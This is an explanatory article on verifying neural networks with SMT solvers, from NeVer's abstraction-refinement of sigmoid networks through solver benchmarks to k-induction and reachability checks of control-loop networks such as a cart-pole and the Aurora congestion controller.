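The tightest limits that NeVer could prove, ±0.575, are 64 percent wider than the range of the training data. Most of this excess comes from the network rather than the abstraction, since the real network leaves ±0.55 on some input. Proving ±0.575, the limits closest to the network's real maximum, took ten refinements, which brought p down to about 0.19, whereas the coarsest boxes were enough to prove ±0.6.

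Starting with small boxes would have been a mistake. For the limits ±0.65, which need no refinement at all, the authors repeated the check with smaller values of p:

| p | Variables in HySAT's encoding | Clauses | HySAT time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 599 | 2,501 | 0.13 s |
| 0.05 | 5,273 | 29,322 | 30.26 s |
| 0.005 | 50,774 | 443,400 | about 27 hours |

Each tenfold gain in precision multiplies the number of variables by about nine or ten. The running time grows by a factor of more than 200 with the first gain and more than 3,000 with the second. It grows this fast even for a network with three hidden neurons, so the method depends on coarse boxes being good enough. Grundt and colleagues tested a box approximation in iSAT again in 2022, alongside other ways of encoding the sigmoid.

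### Repair by retraining

Pulina and Tacchella suspected that spurious counterexamples could also show where the real network was weak, because each one is an input on which a slightly less precise network would break the limits. The first one they tried supported this, because the network predicted that the arm would be at 0.484 metres, while the simulator put it at 0.17. That error was 13 times the root mean squared error from cross-validation.

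They added this input to the training data with the correct position and trained a new network, for which NeVer could prove limits of ±0.4. For comparison, they trained ten networks that each received a random input instead, also with its correct position. The tightest provable limits for these ranged from ±0.47 to ±0.6. A second counterexample brought the limits down to ±0.355, close to ±0.35, compared with ±0.4 to ±0.56 for ten new control networks. However, this was a single sequence of two steps on one small problem, and they had no theoretical explanation for the result. They also found that adding an example sometimes made previously proven limits unprovable.

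This procedure needs a simulator to supply the correct position. Without one, NeVer automates the repair by labelling the spurious counterexample with the network's own prediction, retraining in every round and reducing p as before. This shrank the provable limits to ±0.45, in three rounds and 3.11 seconds. For ±0.425, NeVer still returned "unsafe", after 13 rounds and 24.93 seconds. With p fixed at 0.5 and retraining alone, proving ±0.45 took 36 rounds and 59 seconds. The added examples then amounted to a quarter of the original data, which the authors saw as a high risk of overfitting.

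The automatic version is much weaker evidence for repair than the manual one. Its labels can be badly wrong. For the counterexample above, the network would have learned to repeat 0.484 when the right answer was 0.17. Its result of ±0.45 is also only slightly better than the ±0.47 that one control network reached with a single random example. The authors do not report the repaired networks' prediction errors, so the networks may have become less accurate as their limits tightened.

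Later work continued to combine training and verification. In *NeVer 2.0*, Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella (2020) call NeVer the first package to integrate learning, verification and repair, and set out to do the same for deep networks. In *Art*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019) go further by using the output of an abstract network to guide training.

### Lindsey Kuper's objections

Lindsey Kuper, a computer scientist at Intel Labs, welcomed the method in *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016) but doubted that it would matter in practice. Kuper's first concern was the network's small size. Even a beginner's tutorial on recognising handwritten digits used 60,000 training examples of 784 numbers each, compared with 141 examples of six numbers each for the robot-arm network. Repair seemed even less practical, because it retrains the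 network in a loop and training a large network can take weeks. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) also judged the 2010 networks far too small for most practical applications.

Later verifiers handle much larger networks, but they use different methods. In 2017 a Stanford team used Reluplex, a solver built for ReLU networks, on 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. Duong, Xu and colleagues, in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024), ran their verifier on convolutional and residual networks, two common designs for image recognition. Kuper, whose group worked with the Stanford team, concluded in *Proving that safety-critical neural networks do what they're supposed to* (2017) that progress had been slow partly because most researchers used existing SMT solvers as black boxes, as NeVer did with HySAT.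 Pulina and Tacchella later compared other general solvers in *Challenging SMT solvers to verify neural networks* (2012). Their group's successor to NeVer took part in the 2024 competition of network verifiers, according to Guidotti and Demarchi in *pyNeVer*.

Kuper also found the property dull, because anyone who needs an output between −0.35 and 0.35 can add a line of code that clips values outside that range, with no proof required. This objection is right about the property, but neither clipping the predictions nor proving that they stay within the range would make them accurate. On the input where the network predicted 0.484 and the arm was at 0.17, clipping would return 0.35, which is still wrong by 0.18 metres.

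Properties that link particular inputs to particular outputs are more useful, and a fixed cut-off can't enforce them. For the collision-avoidance networks, the Stanford team proved that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right". Kuper reports that the proof took about 5.4 hours. For another property, the solver found a real counterexample, which confirmed a fault that had also appeared in simulations.

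Another complaint was that the task does not need a neural network, since the arm's position can be computed from its joint angles by adding vectors. The 2012 follow-up used a harder function, from joint positions and velocities to forces and torques. Engineers also have good reasons to train networks on functions they can already compute. *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Airbus, reports that industry routinely uses networks in place of slow engineering simulations. *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* (Urban) verifies one such network. The collision-avoidance networks replaced a 2-gigabyte lookup table, as *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Madhukar, 2022) notes. Knowing the function also helps with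 repairing a network, because it supplies the correct labels.

Finally, Kuper could not see what "safe" would mean for a classifier, which returns a category rather than a number within a range. Within weeks, Xiaowei Huang, Marta Kwiatkowska and two colleagues offered an answer by checking image classifiers for local robustness. In *Thoughts on "Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks"* (2016), Kuper called this an exciting step forward, partly because working layer by layer let the method handle much larger networks. Kuper's main reservation was that it could check only one chosen input at a time. The Stanford team had the same limitation a year later. It checked a few arbitrarily chosen inputs, taking from seconds to hours, but robustness over the whole input domain still seemed out of reach for networks of 300 neurons.

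## General SMT solvers on a common set of networks

NeVer ran slowly on a network with three hidden neurons, but it was unclear whether the cause was HySAT or the task itself. In 2011 Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella tested several leading SMT solvers on neural network verification problems. A year later they published a more extensive evaluation and called the task an outstanding challenge for such solvers. The formulas contained only linear constraints joined by "and", "or" and "not", which general solvers handle well, but the solvers still could not verify networks of practical size.

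### More properties, and a limit of about 20 neurons

The 2010 robot-arm study checked only one kind of property. According to Leofante and colleagues, a group that includes both Pulina and Tacchella, the 2012 evaluation added local properties and sensitivity. For a network F with input domain D, the three kinds are:

- *Global safety*: the output F(x) stays between two limits for every x in D.
- *Local safety*: the output stays within its limits for every x in a chosen region of D, such as a small box around one sample.
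- *Stability*, or global sensitivity: whenever two inputs x and x' in D differ by at most ε, F(x) and F(x') differ by at most δ.

Stability requires the largest formula of these properties because it compares the network's outputs for two unknown inputs. The formula therefore needs two copies of the network, with twice as many neurons. A local property can compare the output with a fixed number, so it needs only one copy.

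The box abstraction from the previous section is also poorly suited to proving stability. The earlier neuron y = sig(4x − 2) has a slope of at most 1, so inputs that differ by at most 0.1 give outputs that differ by at most 0.1. But with boxes of length p = 0.5, the inputs 0.475 and 0.525 fall into neighbouring boxes, one allowing outputs as low as 0.378 and the other as high as 0.625. The abstraction therefore allows a difference of almost 0.25 between the outputs, so it can't prove even a limit of 0.2.

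Later authors roughly agree on how large a network these methods could handle. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2019), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, cite the 2012 evaluation as showing that "monolithic" encodings, which put the whole network into one formula, were limited to 20 hidden neurons. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, write that earlier dedicated tools could handle one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Leofante and colleagues say only that the number of activation functions was "in the order of tens", and they see essentially the same limits in the 2015 work with iSAT3. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives a lower figure, fewer than 10 neurons, but it refers to the 2010 method.

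### Why linear formulas of this size are hard

One cause is the number of cases. At p = 0.5 the abstraction covers the sigmoid with ten boxes, and a solver for linear arithmetic needs a separate condition for each. One of them is

```
(−0.5 ≤ a < 0) implies (0.378 ≤ h ≤ 0.503)
```

where a is the neuron's sum and h its output. Twenty neurons have 10^20 combinations of boxes, compared with about a million combinations of active and inactive for 20 ReLU neurons. Halving p raises the number of boxes per neuron to 24 and the number of combinations to about 4 · 10^27. The weights and input bounds exclude many of these combinations, but the solver has to discover which ones.

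Clause learning may help little here, because in a fully connected network every neuron's sum contains every value from the layer before. A conflict about the output may then depend on the boxes of most hidden neurons at once, so the learned clause excludes very little of the search space. These dense sums also slow the simplex algorithm, which has to update long rows of numbers at every step.

Long decimal weights also slow general solvers down. Training produces weights such as 0.4837261, and these solvers usually calculate with exact fractions so that rounding can't invalidate a proof. Dividing by this weight means multiplying by 10000000/4837261, and further steps multiply such fractions together, so the numerators and denominators grow. Katz and colleagues list floating-point arithmetic, which keeps numbers short by rounding them, among the details crucial to their own solver's speed.

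Replacing the sigmoid with ReLU removes the boxes, but the solver still has to split on whether each neuron is active or inactive. In the worst case it tries every combination, and Katz and colleagues report that this also happens in practice, which limits the approach to very small networks.

### Electric-motor networks in 2023

More than ten years later, Pulina returned to the comparison with two colleagues in *Leveraging Satisfiability Modulo Theory Solvers for Verification of Neural Networks* (Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina, 2023). They wanted to know how much ordinary solvers had improved, so they used no special encodings and left the solvers unchanged. They also included the exact sigmoid, which they call the logistic function, and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), a similar S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1.

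Their data came from an electric motor on a test bench. Sensors recorded it twice a second for 185 hours, producing about 1.3 million readings. The networks use nine measurements, including voltages, currents and the coolant temperature, to predict the motor's torque and the temperatures of two parts of its stator, the part that does not rotate.

Guidotti and colleagues trained five network designs, once each with ReLU, logistic and tanh neurons. Three designs had one hidden layer of 16, 32 or 64 neurons, and the other two had two hidden layers, of 16 and 8 or 32 and 16 neurons. To test a local property, each query gave the solver a reference input and output and asked for an input whose coordinates were all within ε of the reference and for which at least one output differed from the reference by at least δ. Setting ε to 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 and δ to 0.1 or 1 gave six queries per network and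 90 in total. Each solver ran with default settings and a one-hour limit per query.

The authors chose four solvers, partly by their results in the 2022 SMT competition. All four accept ReLU, which the authors wrote as an if-then-else expression. On the 30 ReLU queries, MathSAT and cvc5 solved 29 each, and Z3 and Yices2 solved 26 each. The totals hide a sharp difference between the two tolerances:

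| Solver | Solved at δ = 0.1 | Longest time | Solved at δ = 1 | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathSAT | 15 of 15 | 535.6 s | 14 of 15 | 2,890.8 s |
| cvc5 | 15 of 15 | 18.6 s | 14 of 15 | 2,922.8 s |
| Z3 | 15 of 15 | 0.18 s | 11 of 15 | 1.5 s |
| Yices2 | 15 of 15 | 0.08 s | 11 of 15 | 541.4 s |

All answers were sat at δ = 0.1 and unsat at δ = 1. Yices2 was therefore by far the quickest at finding counterexamples, while MathSAT and cvc5 completed more proofs. Z3 either answered within two seconds or did not answer within the hour. Running all four in parallel would have answered 27 of the 30 queries within five seconds, so naming a single best solver makes little sense for this task.

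The sat answers are odd because they include all five networks at ε = 0.001. A counterexample there would seem to require that a change of 0.001 in the inputs moves an output by 0.1. At that rate, a change of 0.1 in the inputs would move the output by 10. Yet for four of the five networks, the solvers proved that no input within 0.1 of the reference gives an output that is off by 1 or more. Most likely, the reference output was not the network's own output, and the two already differed by more than 0.1 at the reference input. Guidotti and colleagues at one point describe δ as a distance from the "correct" output, which fits this explanation. If so, the unchanged reference input is itself a counterexample, and a solver only has to evaluate the network to find it.

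The unsat answers are valid proofs of a weak property. All data were scaled to between 0 and 1 or between −1 and 1, depending on the activation function. On the narrower scale, a tolerance of 1 covers the whole range of a measured quantity. A prediction could move from the middle of the range to either end without exceeding that tolerance.

### Size and neighbourhood

The proofs at δ = 1 do show how solving time grows. These are the times in seconds for ε = 0.1, with the number of weights worked out from the layer sizes (the networks have no biases):

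| Hidden layers | Weights | MathSAT | cvc5 | Z3 | Yices2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 192 | 4.6 | 7.6 | no answer | 7.6 |
| 16 and 8 | 296 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| 32 | 384 | 182.7 | 254.1 | no answer | no answer |
| 64 | 768 | 2,890.8 | 2,922.8 | no answer | no answer |
| 32 and 16 | 848 | no answer | no answer | no answer | no answer |

Guidotti and colleagues could not tell whether the number of neurons or the number of layers matters more. The number of neurons alone does not explain the results, because no solver could handle the network with 48 neurons in two layers, while MathSAT and cvc5 could handle the one with 64 neurons in a single layer. The number of weights fits better, since MathSAT's times rise with it throughout the table and cvc5's do so at ε = 0.01. This agrees with the explanation that dense sums are a large part of the difficulty, although five networks are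 too few to separate the effect of weights from that of depth.

The size of the neighbourhood matters at least as much. For the network with 64 neurons, MathSAT needed 0.07 seconds at ε = 0.001, 8.4 seconds at ε = 0.01 and 48 minutes at ε = 0.1. A small neighbourhood leaves few ReLU cases to split, but a check of global safety does not have this advantage.

The increase from 20 neurons in 2012 to 64 in 2023 therefore doesn't measure solver progress, because the formulas and computers changed too. The 2012 formulas covered sigmoids with boxes and included properties of the whole domain, whereas the 2023 formulas described ReLU neurons exactly near a single input. Isolating the solvers' progress would require running old and new solvers on the same formulas and the same machine.

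The comparison between solvers within the 2023 evaluation is fairer because all four ran on the same formulas and the same workstation. But each combination of network, ε and δ contributed only one query, so a single anomalous result can greatly affect the comparison. For example, Z3 failed on the smallest network but solved the next larger one in 1.1 seconds.

### Exact sigmoids and tanh

Only two of the four solvers, MathSAT and cvc5, accept exponentials. MathSAT solved seven of the 60 queries with logistic or tanh neurons, and cvc5 solved none. Guidotti and colleagues conclude that solvers of this kind can verify such networks only to a limited extent.

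*Satisfiability Modulo Transcendental Functions via Incremental Linearization* (2018) describes MathSAT's method for exponentials, which resembles NeVer's loop of abstraction and refinement. The solver first treats e^x as an unknown function that could have almost any value. When the search produces a value that doesn't fit the curve of e^x, the solver adds straight-line bounds that exclude it.

Suppose a formula contains y = e^x, with x between 0 and 0.5, and requires y ≥ 1.7. The solver might first try x = 0.25 and y = 2, although e^0.25 is only about 1.28. The curve bends upwards, so it lies below the straight line joining its endpoints, (0, 1) and roughly (0.5, 1.65). Adding this line as an upper bound limits y to about 1.65, so the solver returns unsat. If the value tried for y had been too low, the solver would have added a tangent as a lower bound. Unlike NeVer, this method adds detail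 only where a candidate solution violates the exponential.

A proof may need many such lines for each neuron, and solving time grows steeply with network size. At ε = 0.001 and δ = 1, MathSAT took 2.4 seconds for the logistic network with 16 neurons and almost 25 minutes for the one with 32. The matching ReLU queries took less than 0.05 seconds each. A small neighbourhood usually turns a ReLU network into a linear formula, but a logistic neuron is nonlinear in any neighbourhood. At ε = 0.1, where ReLU neurons do need case splits, the times for the 16-neuron networks were much closer, at 6.1 seconds for logistic and 4.6 for ReLU.

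All seven solved queries were proofs at δ = 1, for networks with 16 neurons, 32 neurons, or 16 and 8. MathSAT settled no logistic or tanh queries at δ = 0.1, even for the smallest network. One possible reason is that a sat answer is harder to justify with exponentials. For a ReLU network, the solver can write down a solution in exact fractions. But e^x is irrational for every nonzero fraction x, so the solver must show that a solution exists without writing out all its values exactly. NeVer got around this by running the real network on the suspected input, which a general solver does not do by itself.

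The result for tanh may owe something to the encoding. Guidotti and colleagues define it as

```
tanh(x) = (e^x − e^−x) / (e^x + e^−x)
```

which contains two different exponentials, e^x and e^−x, and the solver has to approximate both. Their logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), contains one. Since tanh(x) = 2·sig(2x) − 1, the tanh neurons could also have been written with a single exponential. Whether this would have rescued any of the 30 tanh queries is unknown, so the difference between seven logistic proofs and no tanh proofs does not establish that tanh itself is harder.

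Cvc5 failed even though it had won the 2022 competition's division for nonlinear arithmetic over the real numbers. MathSAT had placed only modestly in that competition. The division cvc5 won covers polynomials, and a solver can be excellent at products and powers of variables without being good at exponentials.

The evaluation did not include iSAT3 or dReal. Both search with intervals, so the poor results for MathSAT and cvc5 are little evidence of how iSAT3 and dReal would have performed on these networks.

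The same three authors also tried general solvers on computer vision networks in *Verifying Neural Networks with SMT* (2023) and *Verifying Neural Networks with Non-Linear SMT Solvers* (2023). They were again interested in activation functions that linear solvers can't express. Vision networks are harder to verify than the motor networks because even a 28 by 28 pixel image requires 784 inputs instead of nine.

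Another way to avoid exponentials is to change the network. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) uses the "hard" tanh, which returns −1 for sums below −1, 1 for sums above 1, and the sum itself in between. Each neuron then has three linear cases, so any solver for linear arithmetic can handle the formula. This is exact if the network in use also has hard tanh. If it has ordinary tanh, a proof does not carry over, because hard tanh is a different function, not an abstraction of tanh. At a sum of 1, for example, hard tanh returns 1, whereas tanh returns about 0.76.

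### The same solver with a different formula

Researchers can see how much a result depends on the encoding by keeping the solver and changing the formula. Giacobbe and colleagues did this for a handwritten-digit classifier that used only short integers, as on small embedded chips. Their solver, Boolector, works on the individual bits of these integers. They tested how the network's robustness changed as the integer width increased from 6 to 10 bits.

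The two encodings give the same sum and differ only in the order of addition. The plain version adds the terms of a neuron's sum one after another, so a sum of 784 terms is a chain of 783 additions. The balanced version adds the terms in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on, which takes only ten levels. The solver found every attack within 16 hours when it used balanced sums, with a median of 3 hours and 41 minutes, but it timed out on every instance with more than 6 bits when it used the plain chain.

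This also qualifies the limit of 20 neurons for monolithic encodings, since Giacobbe and colleagues used a monolithic encoding too. Their network had 890 neurons, but that count includes 784 inputs for the pixels and ten outputs for the digits, which leaves 96 hidden neurons. That is still almost five times the earlier limit, although they checked a local property and used a different kind of arithmetic.

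Grundt and colleagues compared three encodings for sigmoid networks, using iSAT for all of them, and the approximation with boxes was clearly the slowest. The difficulties in 2012 may therefore have come partly from the boxes and not only from the solvers.

Pulina and Tacchella's group has since used other tools in its comparisons. *NeVer2* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2024) compares the group's new verifier with α,β-CROWN and NNV, two programs written specifically for neural networks.

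## Checking a network inside a control loop, step by step

The queries so far involve one run of a network, or two runs side by side. A network that controls a machine runs many times a second, and each output affects the next input, so a safety proof has to cover many steps.

### The formula for k steps

Bounded model checking, the search for a run into a bad state within a fixed number of steps, needs three conditions from the user. Start(s) holds for the states in which the system may begin, and Bad(s) holds for the states it must never reach. The *transition relation* Step(s, s') holds if the system can move from s to s' in one step. For a network F that controls a machine with the response G, Step consists of two constraints:

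```
u  = F(s)        the network's action in state s
s' = G(s, u)     the machine's next state
```

At *unrolling depth* k, the formula contains k copies of this relation, each with its own variables:

```
Start(s0) and Step(s0, s1) and ... and Step(s(k−1), sk) and Bad(sk)
```

If the solver returns sat, the solution gives a complete run into a bad state. If it returns unsat at every depth from 0 to k, no run of up to k steps reaches a bad state.

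The example is a tank that loses half its water in every step. A network with a single ReLU neuron sets the amount a pump adds, u = max(0, 3 − x), where x is the current level. The next level is x/2 + u, which equals 3 − x/2 when x is at most 3. The level starts between 1.5 and 2, and the tank overflows above 2.5.

| Step | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.25 |
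| 2 | 1.875 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.0625 |

The solver returns unsat at each of these depths, which proves the tank safe for three steps but doesn't cover the fourth. The tank never overflows, but bounded model checking alone can't prove this, however many depths the solver checks.

Bounded model checking can miss a failure that lies just past the last step checked. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application* (2019) reports bounded model checking of three ReLU controllers with a method that computes exactly where each network is linear. For a pendulum, the method found a run that reaches an unsafe state at step 51, after about 30 minutes of computation. Checking only 50 steps would have correctly found no violation, even though the controller is unsafe.

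### The cart-pole controller

In 2015, Scheibler and colleagues used iSAT3 to check a sigmoid network that controls a *cart-pole*, a standard test problem in control theory. A cart moves left and right along a rail with a pole hinged to it. The pole starts almost upright, and the cart must reach a certain part of the rail without letting the pole fall. The network receives the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, and returns the force to apply to the cart.

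The network was easy to write in iSAT3's language, which has all the operations the network needs. The cart and pole were harder, because their motion follows differential equations with sines, cosines and friction, and iSAT3 doesn't accept differential equations. The team therefore copied the Runge-Kutta method from the C++ simulator used to train the network. This method approximates the motion by estimating the accelerations at several points within a short interval and combining the estimates.

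One step of the model covers 20 milliseconds. The simulator divides it into ten parts and calculates the accelerations four times in each, or 40 times per step. Since iSAT3 has no loops, the team had to write out all ten parts, which produced more than 400 constraints. They also had to rewrite divisions as multiplications, because iSAT3 only accepts operations that are defined for all values.

An unsat answer for this formula is a proof about the simulated cart-pole. The Runge-Kutta method doesn't bound its error, so the real motion may differ slightly. The formula also describes the system only at the end of each 20-millisecond step, so it can't rule out a bad state in between.

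### Two causes of slowness

iSAT3 performed poorly on these formulas, and Scheibler and colleagues identified two causes.

One cause was the minimum progress rule, under which the solver discards small improvements to its intervals. Over hundreds of linked constraints, the discarded improvements add up to much wider intervals. A lower threshold would create millions of literals and enlarge the implication graph, the solver's record of which bounds follow from which. A method that Scheibler and Becker published in 2014 compresses this graph and, according to the University of Freiburg, can cut memory use by up to an order of magnitude. But compression would not have removed the other cause.

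That cause was the order in which the solver handles changed variables. In the earlier example, the constraints are h1 = x + h2 and h2 = x². If x lies in [0, 4], then h2 lies in [0, 16] and h1 in [0, 20]. When the upper limit of x drops to 2, a solver that handles the sum first lowers the upper limit of h1 to 2 + 16 = 18. It then uses the square to lower the limit of h2 to 4, so it has to return to the sum and lower the limit of h1 again, to 6. By then it has updated every other constraint that contains h1, and it must update them all again. Handling the square first would have avoided this repetition.

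A fixed order from inputs to outputs doesn't solve the problem, because the solver also narrows intervals in the opposite direction. A cart-pole formula had hundreds of such constraints, so the solver repeated a considerable amount of work.

### Five functions in place of the constraints

The solver doesn't need most of these intermediate results. Outside the calculation, each step involves only five quantities: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle and angular velocity, and the force. Scheibler and colleagues therefore added five special deduction functions to iSAT3, one for each quantity. Four calculate the next state of the cart and pole, and the fifth calculates the network's output.

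Each function does its whole calculation in one routine. The intermediate results never become solver variables, so the solver can't discard their bounds or process them in a bad order.

The experiments compared the two encodings on two properties, with limits of 900 seconds and 8,000 megabytes of memory. The simple property concerns which states the system can reach from a given range of inputs, and the solver reasons mostly forwards from inputs to outputs. The complex property concerns whether the system can reach a particular set of states, and checking it requires much more reasoning backwards from outputs to inputs.

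| Property and depth | Time, plain constraints | Variables | Time, special functions | Variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, 1 | 2.07 s | 46,907 | 0.34 s | 145 |
| Simple, 2 | 95.10 s | 116,497 | 0.36 s | 253 |
| Simple, 3 | 660.12 s | 187,804 | 0.40 s | 361 |
| Simple, 4 | timeout | 258,198 | 0.43 s | 469 |
| Simple, 5 | timeout | 311,794 | 0.47 s | 577 |
| Simple, 10 | out of memory | 16,739,789 | 0.70 s | 1,417 |
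| Simple, 50 | out of memory | 16,776,270 | 3.01 s | 6,937 |
| Simple, 100 | out of memory | 16,776,270 | 5.94 s | 13,837 |
| Simple, 500 | out of memory | 16,725,363 | 75.32 s | 69,037 |
| Complex, 1 | 6.06 s | 49,189 | 0.41 s | 192 |
| Complex, 2 | 78.04 s | 107,691 | 0.48 s | 330 |
| Complex, 3 | timeout | 193,361 | 0.98 s | 477 |
| Complex, 4 | timeout | 258,535 | 2.88 s | 637 |
| Complex, 5 | timeout | 341,588 | 3.80 s | 775 |
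| Complex, 10 | timeout | 725,342 | 1.74 s | 1,434 |

The variable counts include the literals that iSAT3 creates for bounds during the search, so they are much higher for the plain constraints.

iSAT3 could cover at most three steps, or 60 milliseconds of motion, with plain constraints. The special functions let it cover 500 steps, or ten seconds, but only for the simple property. Experiments with the complex property went no further than 10 steps, or a fifth of a second. The complex property is closer to what a safety proof needs, so the 500-step result overstates the method's progress.

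The long runs also needed more precise arithmetic, because later steps can magnify the error from outward rounding. If each step doubled the error, 500 steps would use up 500 binary digits, and an ordinary floating-point number has 53. Scheibler and colleagues used 64-bit precision at depth 10, 128-bit at depths 50 and 100, and 1,024-bit at depth 500. Extra digits reduce only the rounding error, so the dependency problem would still widen the intervals if the starting states covered a large range.

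The special functions fit one machine and one kind of controller, so a different machine needs new ones. They are also hand-written code inside the solver, so a mistake in them could lead to a false proof.

Scheibler and colleagues concluded that they had not solved safety verification, because their method could handle only fairly small depths and very basic safety properties. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* later cited the study as evidence that networks with 26 nodes were already challenging.

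For its next step, the 2015 team was considering better rules for choosing decisions and Lyapunov's stability theory, which avoids unrolling. A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number, similar to an energy, that falls with every step until the system comes to rest. Finding such a function and proving that it always falls shows that the system is stable over any length of time. *Hyperlyve* (2026) certifies this kind of stability exactly for deep ReLU networks.

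### From k steps to any number of steps

For proofs that cover any number of steps, iSAT3 offers k-induction, Craig interpolation and IC3.

**k-induction** adds a second query to bounded model checking. It drops the condition Start and looks for k good states in a row, followed by a bad one:

```
Step(s0, s1) and ... and Step(s(k−1), sk)
and not Bad(s0) and ... and not Bad(s(k−1)) and Bad(sk)
```

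If the answer is unsat, k consecutive good states are always followed by another good state. If bounded model checking has also shown that the first k states of every run are good, all later states are good too.

For the tank, k = 1 isn't enough. A level of 0.5 is good, but the next level is 2.75, so the tank overflows. The tank can never reach 0.5 from its starting levels, but the query doesn't include that fact. With k = 2 the proof succeeds. If the level is between 0 and 2.5, the next level is at least 1.75, so the one after that is at most 2.125. Together with the unsat answers at depths 0 and 1, this proves that the tank never overflows.

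Larger values of k rule out more of these irrelevant runs but require more copies of the network. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) needs k + 1 copies, because its properties concern the network's output in every state, including the last. For some safe systems, no k is large enough, because a run could stay in unreachable good states for any number of steps before it enters a bad one.

In **interpolation**, the solver uses the proof of an unsat answer to derive a condition, the *interpolant*, that holds for every state the system can reach in one step but for no state from which it could reach an unsafe state in the remaining steps. In the tank with two steps, the interpolant might be "x is between 1 and 2.5". The solver adds these levels to the starting levels and repeats the query. From any level in the enlarged range, the next level is between 1.75 and 2.5, which is still inside the range.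 The range therefore contains every level the tank can ever reach, and none of them is an overflow.

The University of Freiburg's *iSAT-Craig*, an extension of iSAT, brought this method to nonlinear systems. It stops with a proof when its overestimate of the reachable states no longer grows. Later work also built interpolation into iSAT3.

**IC3** doesn't unroll the system, so each query contains only one copy of the transition relation and therefore one copy of the network. According to Winterer and colleagues, this results in many more solver calls, but each is simpler. IC3 keeps a series of sets, where set i contains at least all the good states the system can reach within i steps. It shrinks these sets until two neighbouring ones are equal.

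For the tank, IC3 begins with all good levels and looks for one that leads directly to an overflow. Suppose it finds 0.5. A further query shows that no starting level leads to 0.5, so the solver can exclude it. Excluding levels one at a time would never end, so the solver enlarges the excluded region as far as it can, for example to all levels below 1. From the remaining levels, between 1 and 2.5, the tank can't overflow in one step or drop below 1. This range is a *safe inductive invariant*: it contains all starting states and no bad state, and no step from it leads outside.

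IC3 must enlarge the excluded region well to be fast, and intervals help it do so. Because iSAT3 represents each bound as a literal, it can replace a bound such as x ≤ 5 with the weaker x ≤ 9 and exclude a larger box in one step. But Winterer and colleagues tested their version on unreachable code in software, not on neural controllers, so its value for a sigmoid network in a control loop is unclear.

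### Network controllers from reinforcement learning

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021), from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, presents whiRL 2.0, a tool that applies k-induction to ReLU controllers. It is designed for networks trained by reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from rewards. The group's earlier tool, whiRL 1.0, relied on bounded model checking. It could find violations but could prove properties only under strong assumptions, such as that every run ends after very few steps.

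For each k, the new tool first uses bounded model checking to look for a violation, then k-induction to look for a proof. If both fail, it increases k. It sends the queries to Marabou, an SMT solver built for neural networks.

The main test case was Aurora, which controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Its network takes 30 inputs, three measurements from each of the last ten time steps, and has one hidden layer of 48 ReLU neurons. A positive output raises the sending rate and a negative output lowers it.

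Amir and colleagues wanted to prove that Aurora eventually does the right thing, for example that it raises its rate at some point if network conditions stay excellent. This is a *liveness* property, whereas the properties so far, which require that something bad never happens, are *safety* properties. A single bad state can't violate a liveness property, because the good state might still come later. The query therefore looks for k states in a row that are all not good:

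```
Step(s1, s2) and ... and Step(s(k−1), sk)
and not Good(s1) and ... and not Good(sk)
```

If the solver returns unsat, every stretch of k states contains a good one, which is stronger than "eventually". Under excellent conditions, k = 2 was enough and the proof took a few seconds. The matching property for poor conditions, that Aurora eventually lowers its rate, needed k = 5, and the proof took about 4.5 hours. The five copies of the network together contain 240 ReLU neurons.

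Aurora is easier to unroll than the cart-pole because consecutive inputs share nine of their ten sets of measurements, so each further step adds only three new input values. Five steps involve 42 different values, compared with 150 if the inputs were independent. The formula also allows any new measurements within the stated limits instead of modelling physics, so the solver doesn't have to handle sines and cosines to find the next state. The proof then covers every way the internet might respond within those limits.

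One safety property requires that Aurora never lower its rate when conditions are excellent, but whiRL 1.0 had found inputs for which it does. To measure how serious the fault is, whiRL 2.0 ran a binary search over the size of the decrease, using Marabou to check at each step whether a decrease at least that large could occur. Within seconds, it proved a limit that Aurora's decreases never reach.

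Amir and colleagues ran a similar search on several versions of Aurora, which they had trained on the same data to similar average rewards. They looked for conditions in which each version failed to slow down when it should. In some versions, failures depended on the ratio between the highest and lowest recent measurements of congestion, and in others on the absolute values, a difference the training results would not have shown.

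### Closed-loop verification in 2025 and 2026

Most current tools for controllers with nonlinear physics use *reachability analysis* rather than searching for a single bad run. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) describes this method as computing the set of states the system can reach and checking that it contains no bad state. A tool starts with the set of initial states, passes it through the network and the equations of motion, and repeats this for each step. It has to replace the exact set with a simpler, slightly larger shape, and the excess can grow from step to step.

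An annual competition compares these tools on shared benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents results on 12 benchmarks for four of them, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, none of which is an SMT solver.

One benchmark is a cart-pole with the same 20-millisecond step as in the 2015 study. The controller must bring the pole to rest within eight seconds and hold it there until the tenth, so each run takes 500 steps. CORA was the only tool to verify it, in 227 seconds, and only with the range of each of the four starting values reduced to 40 percent, which leaves less than 3 percent of the original set. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent control steps caused the difficulty, since each can add to the overestimate.

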